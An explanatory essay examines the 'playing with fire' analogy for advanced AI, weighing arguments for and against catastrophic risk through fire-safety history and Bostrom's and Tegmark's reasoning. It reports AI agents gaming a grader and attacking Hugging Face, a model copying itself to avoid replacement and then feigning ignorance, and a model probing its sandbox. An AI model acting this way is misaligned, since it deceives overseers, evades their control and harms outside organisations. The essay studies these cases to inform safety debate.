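# The "playing with fire" comparison for building more capable AI, and its critics

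## What the comparison with fire claims

Critics of the race to build more capable artificial intelligence often compare it to playing with fire. The idiom means taking a foolish risk with something dangerous, usually because the person taking it underestimates the danger. People who apply it to AI mean that developers may lose control of what they are building, and that if they did, other people would be harmed too.

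Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose research helped to found modern AI, used the phrase in an interview with University Affairs of 26 April 2024, *‘We haven’t yet had an AI Hiroshima’* (2024). "Until we understand what we're doing, we're just playing with fire," he said. On 2 December 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders asked Congress to pause work on advanced AI and to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. According to the Hindustan Times article *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*, Sanders said Bengio had recently warned "We're playing with fire" and added that nobody yet knows how to make sure the machines "won't turn against us". Bengio had said almost the same words about machines turning against us at a TED conference in April 2025, according to the *Transcript of The Catastrophic Risks of AI* (2025).

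Other speakers compare building more capable AI to gambling. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic on 8 September 2026, he accused it and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", as CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* reported. Gambling suggests odds and a stake that somebody has chosen to put down, but a child can play with fire without knowing the odds or choosing to stake anything.

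### Explaining and arguing

In an analogy, people use a familiar thing, the source, to reason about a less familiar thing, the target. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, a survey of recent research, gives the example of people talking about arguments as wars, "attacking" one position and "defending" another. War is the source and argument is the target. In the comparison with fire, fire is the source and AI is the target.

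An argument by analogy goes further and infers that the target shares another feature of the source because the two are alike in relevant ways. Someone might reason that AI resembles fire in being useful and hard to contain, that fires have destroyed whole cities, and that AI could therefore do damage on that scale. The argument's strength depends on whether these similarities are relevant to the damage, which philosophers have standards for judging.

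Many comparisons illustrate an argument without being part of it. In the 2024 interview, Bengio also likened advancing AI to a tame grizzly bear that becomes clever enough to leave its cage and take the fish its keepers use as rewards. He then explained without the bear that a system trying to maximise its reward does best by taking control of its surroundings, including the people in them. Rejecting the comparison therefore does not refute the reasoning. On a World Economic Forum podcast, he used a tiger cub to explain that AI systems learn from experience, so their makers cannot tell in advance what they will become.

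Sanders, by contrast, used a comparison as an argument. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reported him telling the Senate that the health department would shut down a restaurant that made its customers sick, yet Congress lets companies develop a product that experts warn could wipe out humanity, without basic safeguards. His argument depends on the comparison, because he is asking legislators to treat like cases alike. An obvious reply is that the restaurant has already made people ill, whereas human extinction is so far a forecast. To answer it, Sanders needs the further claim that some harms are too large to wait for, which the restaurant comparison does not establish.

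### Four claims in one word

"Fire" can carry four different claims about AI, and speakers seldom say which of them they have in mind.

Comparing AI to fire can mean that it is both useful and dangerous. The Greek myth of Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods for humankind and suffered for it, includes both the benefit and the harm. Sanders also accepts that AI is useful. He told senators that he is no Luddite and that AI can benefit health care and scientific research. Fire differs from other useful and dangerous things, such as chainsaws, because it can spread when someone mishandles it.

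The comparison can mean that AI, like fire, can spread beyond its user's control. An incident in July 2026 fits this sense closely. OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by taking actions, often through software tools. According to Mother Jones' *Anthropic staffers sound the alarm—again—on AI catastrophe* (2026), the company gave them cybersecurity problems, some of them impossible. The agents found ways to cheat and tried to get an automated grader to accept the results. Hundreds of them mounted a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn more about how they could exploit the grader. Something can spread without being useful, as smallpox did for centuries.

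A third meaning is that people learn the dangers by getting burnt. OpenAI takes this approach in its policy of "iterative deployment", releasing each model and learning from the problems that turn up. Down To Earth's *‘We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans’* compares the policy to edging towards a cliff to see what the jump looks like. This meaning also lets optimists use the comparison for their own case, as Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, did when he pointed out that humanity learned to harness fire. It doesn't depend on fire's ability to spread, since a hot stove also teaches by burning. But people have to survive the harm to use what they learn, and a fall from a high cliff would kill them.

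Last, "fire" can mean that people do not understand what they are handling. Bengio meant this in 2024, and his word "until" implies that better understanding would end the playing with fire. Sanders made a similar charge in September 2026, when he said that the leaders of the major AI companies publicly acknowledge that they do not fully understand their technology. People can also lose control of something they understand, as when wildfires escape fire crews who understand combustion very well.

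Someone who worries that researchers don't understand AI systems will want research to come before construction, while someone worried about spread will want containment even for systems that researchers understand. Someone who trusts people to learn from accidents may want to keep building carefully. An objection to one of these claims may not apply to the others, so it helps to know which one a speaker is making before disagreeing.

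### Fire among the other analogies

The word "fire" is not alarming on its own. Maas (2023), in *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, collected 55 analogies for AI and listed what each tends to draw policymakers' attention to. He sorted them by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, or its side effects.

Maas lists fire among the uses, under "generally enabling technology", beside electricity and the internal combustion engine. The issues he attaches to that entry are largely economic, namely application across many sectors, increasing returns to scale, and effects on inequality, and he does not mention burning there. He puts nuclear weapons under a different heading, "critical strategic asset", which directs attention to races between states and to proliferation, the spread of a dangerous technology to more actors. How far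 the nuclear parallel holds is a separate dispute. Maas lists catastrophic risk separately, among the side effects, and includes the question of whether to pause AI development in that entry.

"Playing with fire" therefore belongs in two parts of the catalogue. Fire is grouped with electricity, but the whole phrase means courting catastrophe, and most of the alarm comes from the word "playing". An executive who calls AI the new fire and a scientist who says that we are playing with it both compare AI to fire, but they emphasize different features of fire. In its account of Maas's work, The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* stresses that each framing brings out some qualities of AI and obscures others.

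One scholar's classification is modest evidence of how people in general hear the word. Maas calls his survey non-exhaustive, and he did not set out to count how often people use each analogy. There is also little research on the language of AI danger. Making Science Public found dozens of papers on other AI metaphors, but no academic study devoted to the metaphors of AI safety.

### The argument in full

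Without the imagery, the case that people make when they say "playing with fire" runs roughly as follows.

1. Developers are building something very powerful.
2. They cannot reliably control it.
3. A failure could spread to everyone.
4. Therefore they should slow down, stop or submit to rules.

None of the three premises refers to fire, so critics can be right that comparisons prove nothing about AI risk without refuting any of them. Their objection removes only the support that the comparison with fire was meant to add. Mother Jones, for example, argues for alarm without using an analogy. It claims that AI already surpasses people in important domains, that companies are improving it rapidly, and that no one knows how to keep it reliably in line with human goals.

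The premise about power concerns frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, and the superintelligence that might follow from them. In his TED talk Bengio said that companies openly aim to build machines smarter than people. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, who heads AI at Meta, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving" in a post covered by Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Two months earlier Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told CBS News that today's systems are "nowhere near matching or exceeding the general capabilities of humans". Mother Jones reported in September that OpenAI had shared a solution to one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. This is strong evidence of mathematical ability but weaker evidence of ability across the full range of things people do, so it does not quite settle the disagreement.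 People who regard AI as an ordinary technology, a successor to electricity, challenge the premise most strongly. They also doubt that capability in the laboratory quickly becomes power in the world.

Control is largely a question of alignment, the work of making an AI system's behaviour and goals match what its developers or users intend. Bengio (2025), in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, described an experiment by Apollo, a group that tests AI systems. An AI model was given a task and read in its input files that a new version would replace it. In its written reasoning, it planned to copy itself into the new version's place, and it then ran the command to do so. When a human asked what had happened, the model reasoned about how to avoid a shutdown, decided to play dumb, and answered that it did not know.

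Bengio said that this was a controlled experiment and that nothing had escaped. It shows what a model will do when researchers stage the temptation, but not how often it would do so unprompted. The Hugging Face attack is harder to dismiss because nobody staged that part of it. In September 2026, moments before announcing its Astra model, OpenAI conceded that it was increasingly unable to control or even monitor the systems it was building, according to Cyprus Mail's *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (2026). But Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, calls the situation "still controllable" in The Standard's *Doomsday tech*. People who expect humanity to master AI as it mastered fire can accept that control is poor now, because they claim it will improve with practice. Their argument depends a good deal on whether small failures would give warning in time.

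The boldest premise is that a failure could reach everyone. This premise brings in existential risk, which means the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, though journalists often use the term for extinction alone. The idea has also been raised within the industry. Truthdig's *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence* notes that Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

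Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described in The Standard how AI might cause human extinction. An AI that found humans in its way could use robots to make and spread new pathogens, or could provoke a nuclear war by hacking into early-warning systems. Russell added that current systems do not pose this danger and that for the next year or two he worries more about human misuse. Rafizadeh, in *AI*, an opinion piece sympathetic to the warnings, grants that such scenarios remain speculative. There have been incidents that support the premise about loss of control, but the premise about extinction rests only on reasoning about systems that do not yet exist. People also dispute whether any mistake with AI would be beyond repair and whether anyone can calculate the danger in advance. Evan Hubinger, who leads safety research at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans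 within a decade above 10 percent. Abbass calls such percentages "absolutely unscientific".

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion also requires a rule for acting under uncertainty. In the same talk, Bengio says that people should take precautions when a possible harm is extremely severe and its likelihood is unknown, as they do when they decline to engineer the atmosphere with models that are not good enough. Sanders made much the same argument in the Senate, where he conceded that the experts' fears might be misplaced but said that he would "rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*).

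The conclusion also assumes that holding back would make people safer, and some who accept every premise disagree with Sanders on this. Anthropic has argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry. President Trump, who calls the alarm a "hoax", says that a slowdown would only help China. Neither argument applies to a slowdown that binds everyone. In July 2026, more than 1,000 technology workers, including Anthropic's chief executive, asked Washington to support one. Anthropic later announced its own delay in training its next frontier model, as IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* noted. Sanders's bill goes further and would ban superintelligence outright and halt other advanced systems until safety regulations are in place. Advocates of a joint slowdown tend to cite nuclear weapons treaties, rather than fire, as a precedent for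 rules that hold rivals to the same limits.

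## The view that AI can be mastered as fire was

Google's Sundar Pichai is the best-known advocate of this view. At an event in San Francisco in January 2018, he called AI "more profound than, I don't know, electricity or fire". When the journalist Kara Swisher, who was moderating, remarked that fire is pretty good, Pichai answered, "Well, it kills people, too." He added that people had learned to harness fire but had to overcome its downsides, so they should be concerned about AI. In April 2023 he told American television viewers that AI was more profound than fire. Prakash (2023), in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says that A.I. could be ‘more profound’*, pointed out that he had been saying so for five years.

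Some of the press objected to this claim. Gizmodo (2018) called it "an obscenely arrogant thing to say", arguing that people found fire and electricity in nature and harnessed them, whereas engineers make AI in an office. Computing's *Google boss Sundar Pichai claims that AI will be "more profound..."* objected that fire let early humans move to colder places and safely eat a wider range of foods, and that AI cannot run without electricity.

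Both objections are mostly about whether AI matters as much as fire. Pichai could be wrong about that and still be right that people can learn to harness AI. But people found fire, whereas they make AI, and that difference affects how long their lessons stay useful. Fire burns the same way in every century, so what Londoners learned from it in 1666 still held in New York in 1911. AI developers replace their models every few months, and a lesson about one model may not hold for the next.

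In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, the host asks Pichai how likely AI is to destroy civilisation, and he replies that the underlying risk is "actually pretty high". This separates him from people who regard AI as an ordinary technology with ordinary risks. He is still optimistic because he thinks that if the risk is high, all of humanity will at some point want to prevent the disaster, and that people can solve almost any problem they work on together.

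The best support for this argument comes from the history of fire. People used fire for hundreds of thousands of years without understanding it. They learned much of what they know about fire safety from fires in real buildings, and disasters gave them reasons to change the rules. Anyone who insisted on understanding fire before using it would have had to wait until the 1770s, when Antoine Lavoisier explained the role of oxygen. This is a serious reply to Bengio's remark that we are playing with fire "until we understand what we're doing".

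### How people made fire safer

The Great Fire of London began in a bakery on 2 September 1666 and burned for about four days. It destroyed some 13,200 houses and 87 churches, though only a handful of deaths were recorded. A French watchmaker, Robert Hubert, falsely confessed to starting the fire, and the authorities hanged him even though he had not reached London until after it began. The king's council eventually attributed the fire to the hand of God, a great wind and a very dry season.

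Parliament still passed a sensible law within five months, and it didn't need to know who or what had started the fire to do so. The Rebuilding Act of 1667 required outer walls of brick or stone, set heights and wall thicknesses for four classes of house, and provided for surveyors to enforce the rules.

Londoners had known for centuries that timber and thatch were dangerous. The city banned thatched roofs after a fire in 1212, and in the decades before 1666 the Crown issued proclamations in favour of brick, but many builders ignored them. The Great Fire created the will to enforce such rules and cleared a large area in which to apply them. The City did not burn on that scale again until the bombing of 1940. Brick was not the only reason, because fire insurance and parish fire engines arrived in the following decades. But Southwark, across the river and outside the Act, lost hundreds of houses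 to a fire in 1676.

The inquiry in New York did much better. On 25 March 1911, a fire at the Triangle Waist Company, on the top three floors of a ten-storey building, killed 146 garment workers, most of them young immigrant women. A locked door blocked one way out, the fire escape collapsed, and the fire department's ladders were too short. The state legislature set up a Factory Investigating Commission, which could compel witnesses to testify and inspected more than 1,800 workplaces in its first year. New York then passed dozens of laws on factory conditions, requiring fire drills, sprinklers in many tall factories, and exit doors that stayed unlocked during working hours.

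Here too, people had known enough to act earlier. Manufacturers had been selling automatic sprinklers since the 1870s, and about 25 women had died in a factory fire in nearby Newark four months before. The new laws applied only in New York, and rules also need inspectors to enforce them. In 1991 a fire killed 25 people at a chicken-processing plant in Hamlet, North Carolina, where the managers had kept exits locked.

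People can also forget what they have learned about fire. In 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, killed 72 people. It spread up panels with a plastic core that builders had fixed to the outside during a refurbishment. In its final report, published in 2024, the public inquiry blamed decades of failure by government and the construction industry. London had replaced timber with brick three and a half centuries earlier, but the panels again put combustible material on the outside of a building.

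Statistics on fire deaths show progress. The National Fire Protection Association, which writes many American fire codes, estimates that fires killed about 7,400 civilians in the United States in 1977 and about 3,700 in 2023. The population grew by roughly half over the period, so the average American's chance of dying in a fire fell by about two-thirds.

The association's estimates come from a survey of fire departments rather than a full count, and they start too late to show what the laws after the Triangle fire achieved. They also cannot separate the effect of rules from the effects of smoke alarms or the decline in smoking. Deaths per thousand reported home fires have not fallen since 1980, which suggests that most of the drop in deaths came from fewer fires rather than more survivable ones. Progress has also been uneven across the world. The World Health Organization puts deaths from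 burns, including scalds, at about 180,000 a year, most of them in poorer countries.

### Why the learning worked, and where it failed

In each of these disasters, the harm came within hours or days and everyone could see it, so nobody argued about whether a disaster had happened. The damage was local, so the rest of the country could send help and write laws. Investigators could find the cause or, as in London, at least learn enough about what had fed the flames to write a useful rule. The survivors also had the power to change the rules and to make builders and factory owners obey them.

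Coal smoke shows what happens when some of these conditions are missing. Londoners' fires also poisoned the air, but that harm was gradual and spread over the whole city, and nobody could trace a death to a particular chimney. Edward I tried to ban burning coal in London in the early 1300s. Parliament passed the Clean Air Act about 650 years later, in 1956, after a smog in December 1952 had killed thousands of people. The Rebuilding Act had taken five months. Carbon dioxide from burning fuel is a harder case because it is invisible and its effects reach the whole world.

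Pichai has compared AI with climate change as well as with fire. In a BBC interview that Gizmodo covered, he said that AI, like the climate, would affect everyone, that no country could make itself safe alone, and that this shared exposure would draw people together. But governments have struggled for decades to agree on cutting emissions. If AI's dangers are more like those of climate change than those of fire, the history of fire gives much less reason to share Pichai's optimism that people will respond in time.

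### Gradual release as a safety policy

AI companies try to learn from failures while the failures are still small. In CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?* (2023), Pichai said Google was holding back more advanced versions of its chatbot Bard to give society time to get used to the technology. User feedback from Bard's limited release, he said, would also help Google build stronger safety layers before it deployed more capable models.

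In early 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* set out this reasoning at greater length. It described two ways artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work, might arrive. If it came as a sudden jump, developers could only practise for that moment and treat today's systems more cautiously than their abilities seem to require. If it came as one step in a long series, developers could learn to make each system safe by watching people use the one before. OpenAI said it used to expect the jump but now expects the series, and concluded that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

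OpenAI's main example is GPT-2, a language model that it at first declined to release in full in 2019 because it feared misuse. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, calls that worry misplaced in retrospect but credits it with leading OpenAI to the strategy of iterative deployment. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputes this account. He argues that OpenAI was already following the gradual approach because it released GPT-2 in stages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. Brundage has a good point, since OpenAI did not know in 2019 how the release would turn out, and its caution could have been reasonable even if the danger never appeared.

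OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) is an account of the policy working roughly as intended. OpenAI let some of its staff use, under monitoring, a model that could work on a task for very long periods, and they saw it take unwanted actions that the existing safety tests had not caught. The company withdrew the model, built new tests from those failures, and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows a whole series of actions instead of judging each one separately. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. It judged the ones they missed to be minor, so it gave staff limited access again.

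As after the Triangle fire, a failure led to an inquiry, a new rule and a check on the result, but this time nobody had to die. It is the best evidence here for the view that people can master AI by practice. But OpenAI investigated itself, whereas New York did not leave the Triangle inquiry to the factory's owners. OpenAI also replayed only a small set of cases and chose which details to publish.

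OpenAI has since moved towards asking for evidence in advance. It delayed its Astra model later that summer, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) said that only a small group of testers would at first have access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about the risks, like those the aviation and nuclear industries use. The company admitted that it could not yet make such arguments as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

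OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (latest version 18 November 2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before its release to the public. OpenAI said it was holding back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its own standards. Building inspectors similarly check the exits before they let anyone move in. Under this policy, developers still learn from failures, but they no longer rely on public release to reveal them.

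Governments have begun to require AI companies to report safety incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and the European Union's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving the most capable general models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models under both laws, though its procedures apply mainly to released models and only in some cases to those the company uses internally. The United States had no equivalent national law when Lehane (2026) said in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI wanted to work with Congress on mandatory safety requirements.

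### Whether AI meets the same conditions

Harm from AI is harder to notice than harm from fire. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI began a broad review of what its models had been doing. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Some of them had probably not noticed the activity, whereas a factory owner would not need to be told that his factory had burned down.

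Whether the harm stays local depends largely on how a company releases its model. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it from every user at once, which is not possible with fire. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* called for public standards on when a developer should "pull a model from production use". But if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can keep a copy and the developer can no longer withdraw it. A badly built house endangers its own street, but a flaw in a single model used by many millions of people reaches all of them at once.

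Some harms from AI are quick and obvious, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Others would build up slowly, as the harm from coal smoke did. OpenAI's list of possible failures includes rising inequality and shifts in society's dominant values. Such changes could take years, and people would disagree about whether AI had caused them or even whether they were harmful. Gradual release gives little protection against such harms, because a company could release several more models before anyone was sure what the first had done.

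When an AI agent goes wrong, investigators can often reconstruct what it did from its logs, and many current models write out reasoning that people can read. A fire leaves no comparable record. Explaining why training produced the agent's behaviour is much harder. In 2023 Pichai called AI systems a "black box" and said that developers could not quite tell why a model gets something wrong, although their ability to do so was improving.

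The Rebuilding Act suggests that people can sometimes control a danger they can't explain. A brick wall holds back a fire whatever started it, and cutting an AI system off from the internet may hold back a model whose behaviour nobody can explain. But a model, unlike a fire, can look for a way round the barrier. OpenAI reported that its long-running model, unlike earlier ones, often kept trying when it met a restriction, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox, the closed computing environment meant to contain it. Safety rules for AI may therefore become ineffective sooner than safety rules for buildings.

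Speed is both a problem and an advantage in managing AI. Pichai conceded in 2023 that institutions seem to adapt more slowly than the technology changes, but he took comfort from the number of people who had started worrying early. Engineers can also correct software far faster than a city can replace its houses. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a security failure in September 2026, rebuilt its defences, and resumed on 1 October. The repairs were quick, but it is not clear how good they were, since METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, said later that month that they had not verified OpenAI's fixes for a separate set of weaknesses they had found.

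Fire safety also depended on people outside the business who could impose rules on it. OpenAI itself decided to pause parts of its training in August 2026, as its internal policy required, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as the company's first such pause over safety. But a company can rewrite its internal policy, and its competitors need not have one. People who hope to master AI as earlier generations mastered fire therefore have good reason to want inspectors and binding rules. Pichai himself has said that "over time, there has to be regulation".

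They also need early failures to be small enough to survive. OpenAI accepts that AI could do damage ranging from painful setbacks to an "irrecoverable loss of human thriving", and no inquiry could repair the latter. It plans to advance in small steps, which works only if the steps really are small. OpenAI itself warns that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and Altman expects new systems to become increasingly hard to predict.

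## The view that some mistakes with AI could not be repaired

Londoners could rebuild after 1666, and New Yorkers could rewrite their factory laws after 1911, because nearly everyone in both cities had survived the fire. An irreparable failure leaves nobody able to correct the mistake and try again. People who fear that AI could cause one usually accept that fire safety improved through learning from accidents, but they doubt that this would work for a technology powerful enough to leave no second chance.

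Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, made this argument with fire as his example in *Life 3.0* (2017), a book about the future of AI. Overcoming Bias' *Tegmark's Book of Foom* quotes the passage. Tegmark recalls that people repeatedly messed up with fire before they invented the fire extinguisher, fire exit, fire alarm and fire department. Learning from mistakes worked because accidents were usually few and limited, so a technology's benefits outweighed the harm. But technology keeps getting more powerful, and Tegmark expects that sooner or later a single accident could do enough harm to outweigh all of a technology's benefits. From then on, people have to prevent even the first accident. He adds that society already invests more in nuclear reactor safety than in mousetrap safety.

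This passage doesn't quite describe irreparable failure, because an accident could outweigh all of a technology's benefits and still leave survivors who would know better next time. Tegmark went further in a radio interview that PRI (2017) turned into an article. With nuclear weapons and superhuman AI, he said, learning from mistakes is "a terrible strategy", and people should get things right the first time because "that's probably the only chance we have". People can evidently draw quite different policies from this premise. Tegmark wanted more safety research and thought it impossible to stop technology, but the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit he leads, has since organised a petition to halt the development of superintelligence (CBS News, September 2026).

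The economist Robin Hanson, who writes the blog Overcoming Bias, is not convinced that technology in general increasingly calls for prevention. He considers nuclear power a particularly bad example, because regulators have arguably killed it with excessive precautions. Prevention has drawbacks, and power companies that didn't build reactors often burned coal instead. But too much caution about reactors doesn't show that people could recover from every kind of accident. Hanson's better objection concerns AI itself. Even if there were a general trend, he says, Tegmark needs AI to be a huge exception to it, a technology that could kill everyone the first time anything goes wrong. Hanson expected a 350-page book to argue for this in detail, but he thinks Tegmark offers little more than suspicions.

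### Children playing with a bomb

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, had already tried to explain in *Superintelligence* (2014) why AI might be such an exception. Thornhill (2016), in *Artificial intelligence*, quotes the book's best-known comparison: "we humans are like small children playing with a bomb". The bomb stands for an intelligence explosion, which the British mathematician I. J. Good described in the 1960s. A machine that was better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design an even better one, until people were far behind.

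Bostrom compares humanity to children playing with a bomb. Unlike a child who burns a finger, they wouldn't survive to learn from their mistake. He says we have little idea when the bomb will go off. The longer passage in Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes* adds that a sensible child would put the bomb down, back out of the room and find an adult. But there are many children, each with a separate trigger, and "some little idiot is bound to press the ignite button". There is no adult to call, since no world authority can take the bomb away from everyone. Bostrom therefore doesn't expect the good sense of most developers to be enough to prevent an explosion.

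The comparison leaves out the value Bostrom saw in superintelligence, because a bomb is of no use to a child. He told Thornhill that it would be a tragedy if nobody ever developed superintelligence. He wanted people to start work early on controlling it, and in 2016 he considered it premature to regulate AI research as a whole.

The weakest part of the bomb comparison is its suggestion that the change would be sudden. Hanson points out that technology has mostly improved gradually and that leading teams have usually been only modestly ahead of their rivals. Under those conditions, it makes sense to wait for concrete problems before trying to prevent more of them. *Life 3.0* opens with a story in which a small team's AI redesigns its own software several times in a few hours and helps its makers take over the world within months, while no other team comes close. Hanson replies that even humans,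 once they could talk, reason and copy one another, took about a million years to take over. In another Overcoming Bias essay, he asks how Bostrom's imagined project could become better at software innovation than the rest of the world combined, when the rest of the world is already trying as hard as it can.

Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, identifies the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much further improvement a system gets by using its intelligence to make itself more intelligent. To take some invented numbers, suppose an AI makes itself 10% better at design. If each later round yields half the percentage gain of the one before (5%, then 2.5%, and so on), the system will never get more than about 21% better than it was at the start. If each round instead yields another 10%, it will be more than a hundred times better after 50 rounds. If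 the rounds also get shorter, that could happen before anyone has time to respond.

Gradual growth in AI's abilities would make an irreparable failure less likely, but wouldn't rule one out. Companies could spend twenty years handing over power grids, armies and laboratories to AI systems, then discover that they couldn't take them back. People can also sometimes cope with rapid growth. The Roots of Progress notes that fire is itself a chain reaction that grows exponentially, and that the telegraph and telephone helped by getting the alarm to firefighters sooner. The danger depends on whether AI improves faster than people can notice a problem and respond. According to CBS News, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says the industry has convinced itself it can work out how to control superintelligence "on the fly". That plan would be reasonable if growth were slow, but reckless otherwise.

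### An urn of inventions

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) widens the argument from AI to technology in general. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than wise policy.

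He asks readers to imagine that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Real bombs require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. In the imagined case, governments could hardly confiscate all the world's glass and metal, and they could not keep the method secret for long because other scientists would rediscover it. If even one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, that would be thousands of people. Nobody knew before studying the physics that bombs would be hard to make.

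Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and getting states to cooperate. He regards this as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. As a share of the world's population, that death toll is more than double that of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic combined. Survivors could still rebuild and learn from it, so the hypothesis could be true even if humanity could eventually recover from every mistake. Only a stronger version, which Bostrom defines but doesn't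 adopt as his main one, concerns existential risk.

A disaster can happen without anyone intending it. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb that they expected to release about 6 megatons, and it released 15. They had wrongly assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing to the explosion. Fallout poisoned the inhabitants of nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom argues that intelligent people can study a technology carefully and still miss something important. If the scientists had made a similar mistake about a danger to the whole planet, nobody would have survived to correct it.

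AI appears in the paper mainly in a note about competition. The leading developer in a race to superintelligence might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone willing to take greater risks. That developer might understand the danger and still go ahead, so better knowledge wouldn't solve this problem, although an agreement among the developers might.

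The absence of a black ball so far is hard to interpret. It could mean that such technologies are rare or impossible, but people would see the same record in any case, because nobody would be left to discuss the urn if humanity had drawn one. Bostrom also concedes that researchers often have clues about where an invention will lead, whereas the colour of each ball in a simple urn is a complete surprise. He suggests imagining balls with different textures that hint at their colours, and strings between some of them, so that one invention pulls out others. A dangerous technology may also stop being dangerous once people invent an affordable defence against it. This partly supports the optimists, because people who foresee a danger can work on the defence first.

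### Fifty attempts

Small risks add up as more systems are built. To use invented numbers, suppose that developers build 50 very capable systems, each with an independent 1% chance of irreparable failure. The chance that none of them fails irreparably is 0.99^50, or about 61%, so the chance that at least one does is about 39%. For 100 systems it is about 63%, and it keeps rising towards certainty as the number of systems grows.

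A good record would not be very reassuring in this example. With a 1% risk per system, people would have about a 90% chance of getting through the first ten systems without an irreparable failure, so ten successes would tell them little about whether the risk was 1% or zero.

Suppose instead that developers learn as they go. The chance of irreparable failure starts at 1% and falls by a tenth with each system, to 0.9%, then 0.81%, and so on. The total chance over 50 systems is then about 9.5%. It would hardly rise further even if developers kept building forever, because the later risks are tiny.

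People who expect us to master AI as we mastered fire believe that something like this will happen. Their opponents reply that each new system is also more capable than the last, so the chance could stay the same or even rise. If it started at 1% and grew by a fiftieth with each system, it would reach about 2.6% by the last one, and the total chance across all the systems would be about 57%. The risk of *irreparable* failure has to fall, but developers might become very good at preventing ordinary errors, such as a chatbot inventing a reference, without learning much about controlling a system that can outwit them.

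The assumption of independence matters just as much. Suppose that all 50 systems rely on the same method, that the method has a 1% chance of containing a fatal flaw, and that the flaw would cause a disaster in the first system. Anyone who survived the first system would survive all of them, so the total chance of disaster would be 1% instead of 39%. But a shared flaw might do nothing until systems reached a certain level of ability, in which case forty safe systems would be poor evidence that the forty-first was safe.

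Independence also explains why Bostrom worries about so many children having their own triggers. He notes in the 2019 paper that if people each have an independent chance of taking some action, the probability that at least one of them takes it approaches certainty as their number grows. None of them has to be malicious. If a hundred well-meaning laboratories each estimate the danger of a new system, some will underestimate it, and the one that underestimates it most may be the one that launches it.

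Bostrom told Thornhill that some precautions make sense whether the risk is 1% or 80%. This is persuasive for safety research, which costs little compared with what it might prevent, but less so for a ban on superintelligence, which would also mean giving up the benefits. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, makes this objection in The Spectator's *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence* (2025). He takes the danger seriously but wants to weigh it against nuclear war, climate change and the diseases that AI might help to cure. The calculation above includes only the risk of building the systems, not the risk of doing without them.

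### Why fire may be too mild a comparison

Some people think that comparing AI to fire understates the danger, because fire has no goals. It may cross a river when the wind carries embers over the water, but it doesn't study the fire brigade's plans or deceive the people fighting it. These critics prefer comparisons with animals, which do have goals, or with engineering problems in which a small mistake can be fatal.

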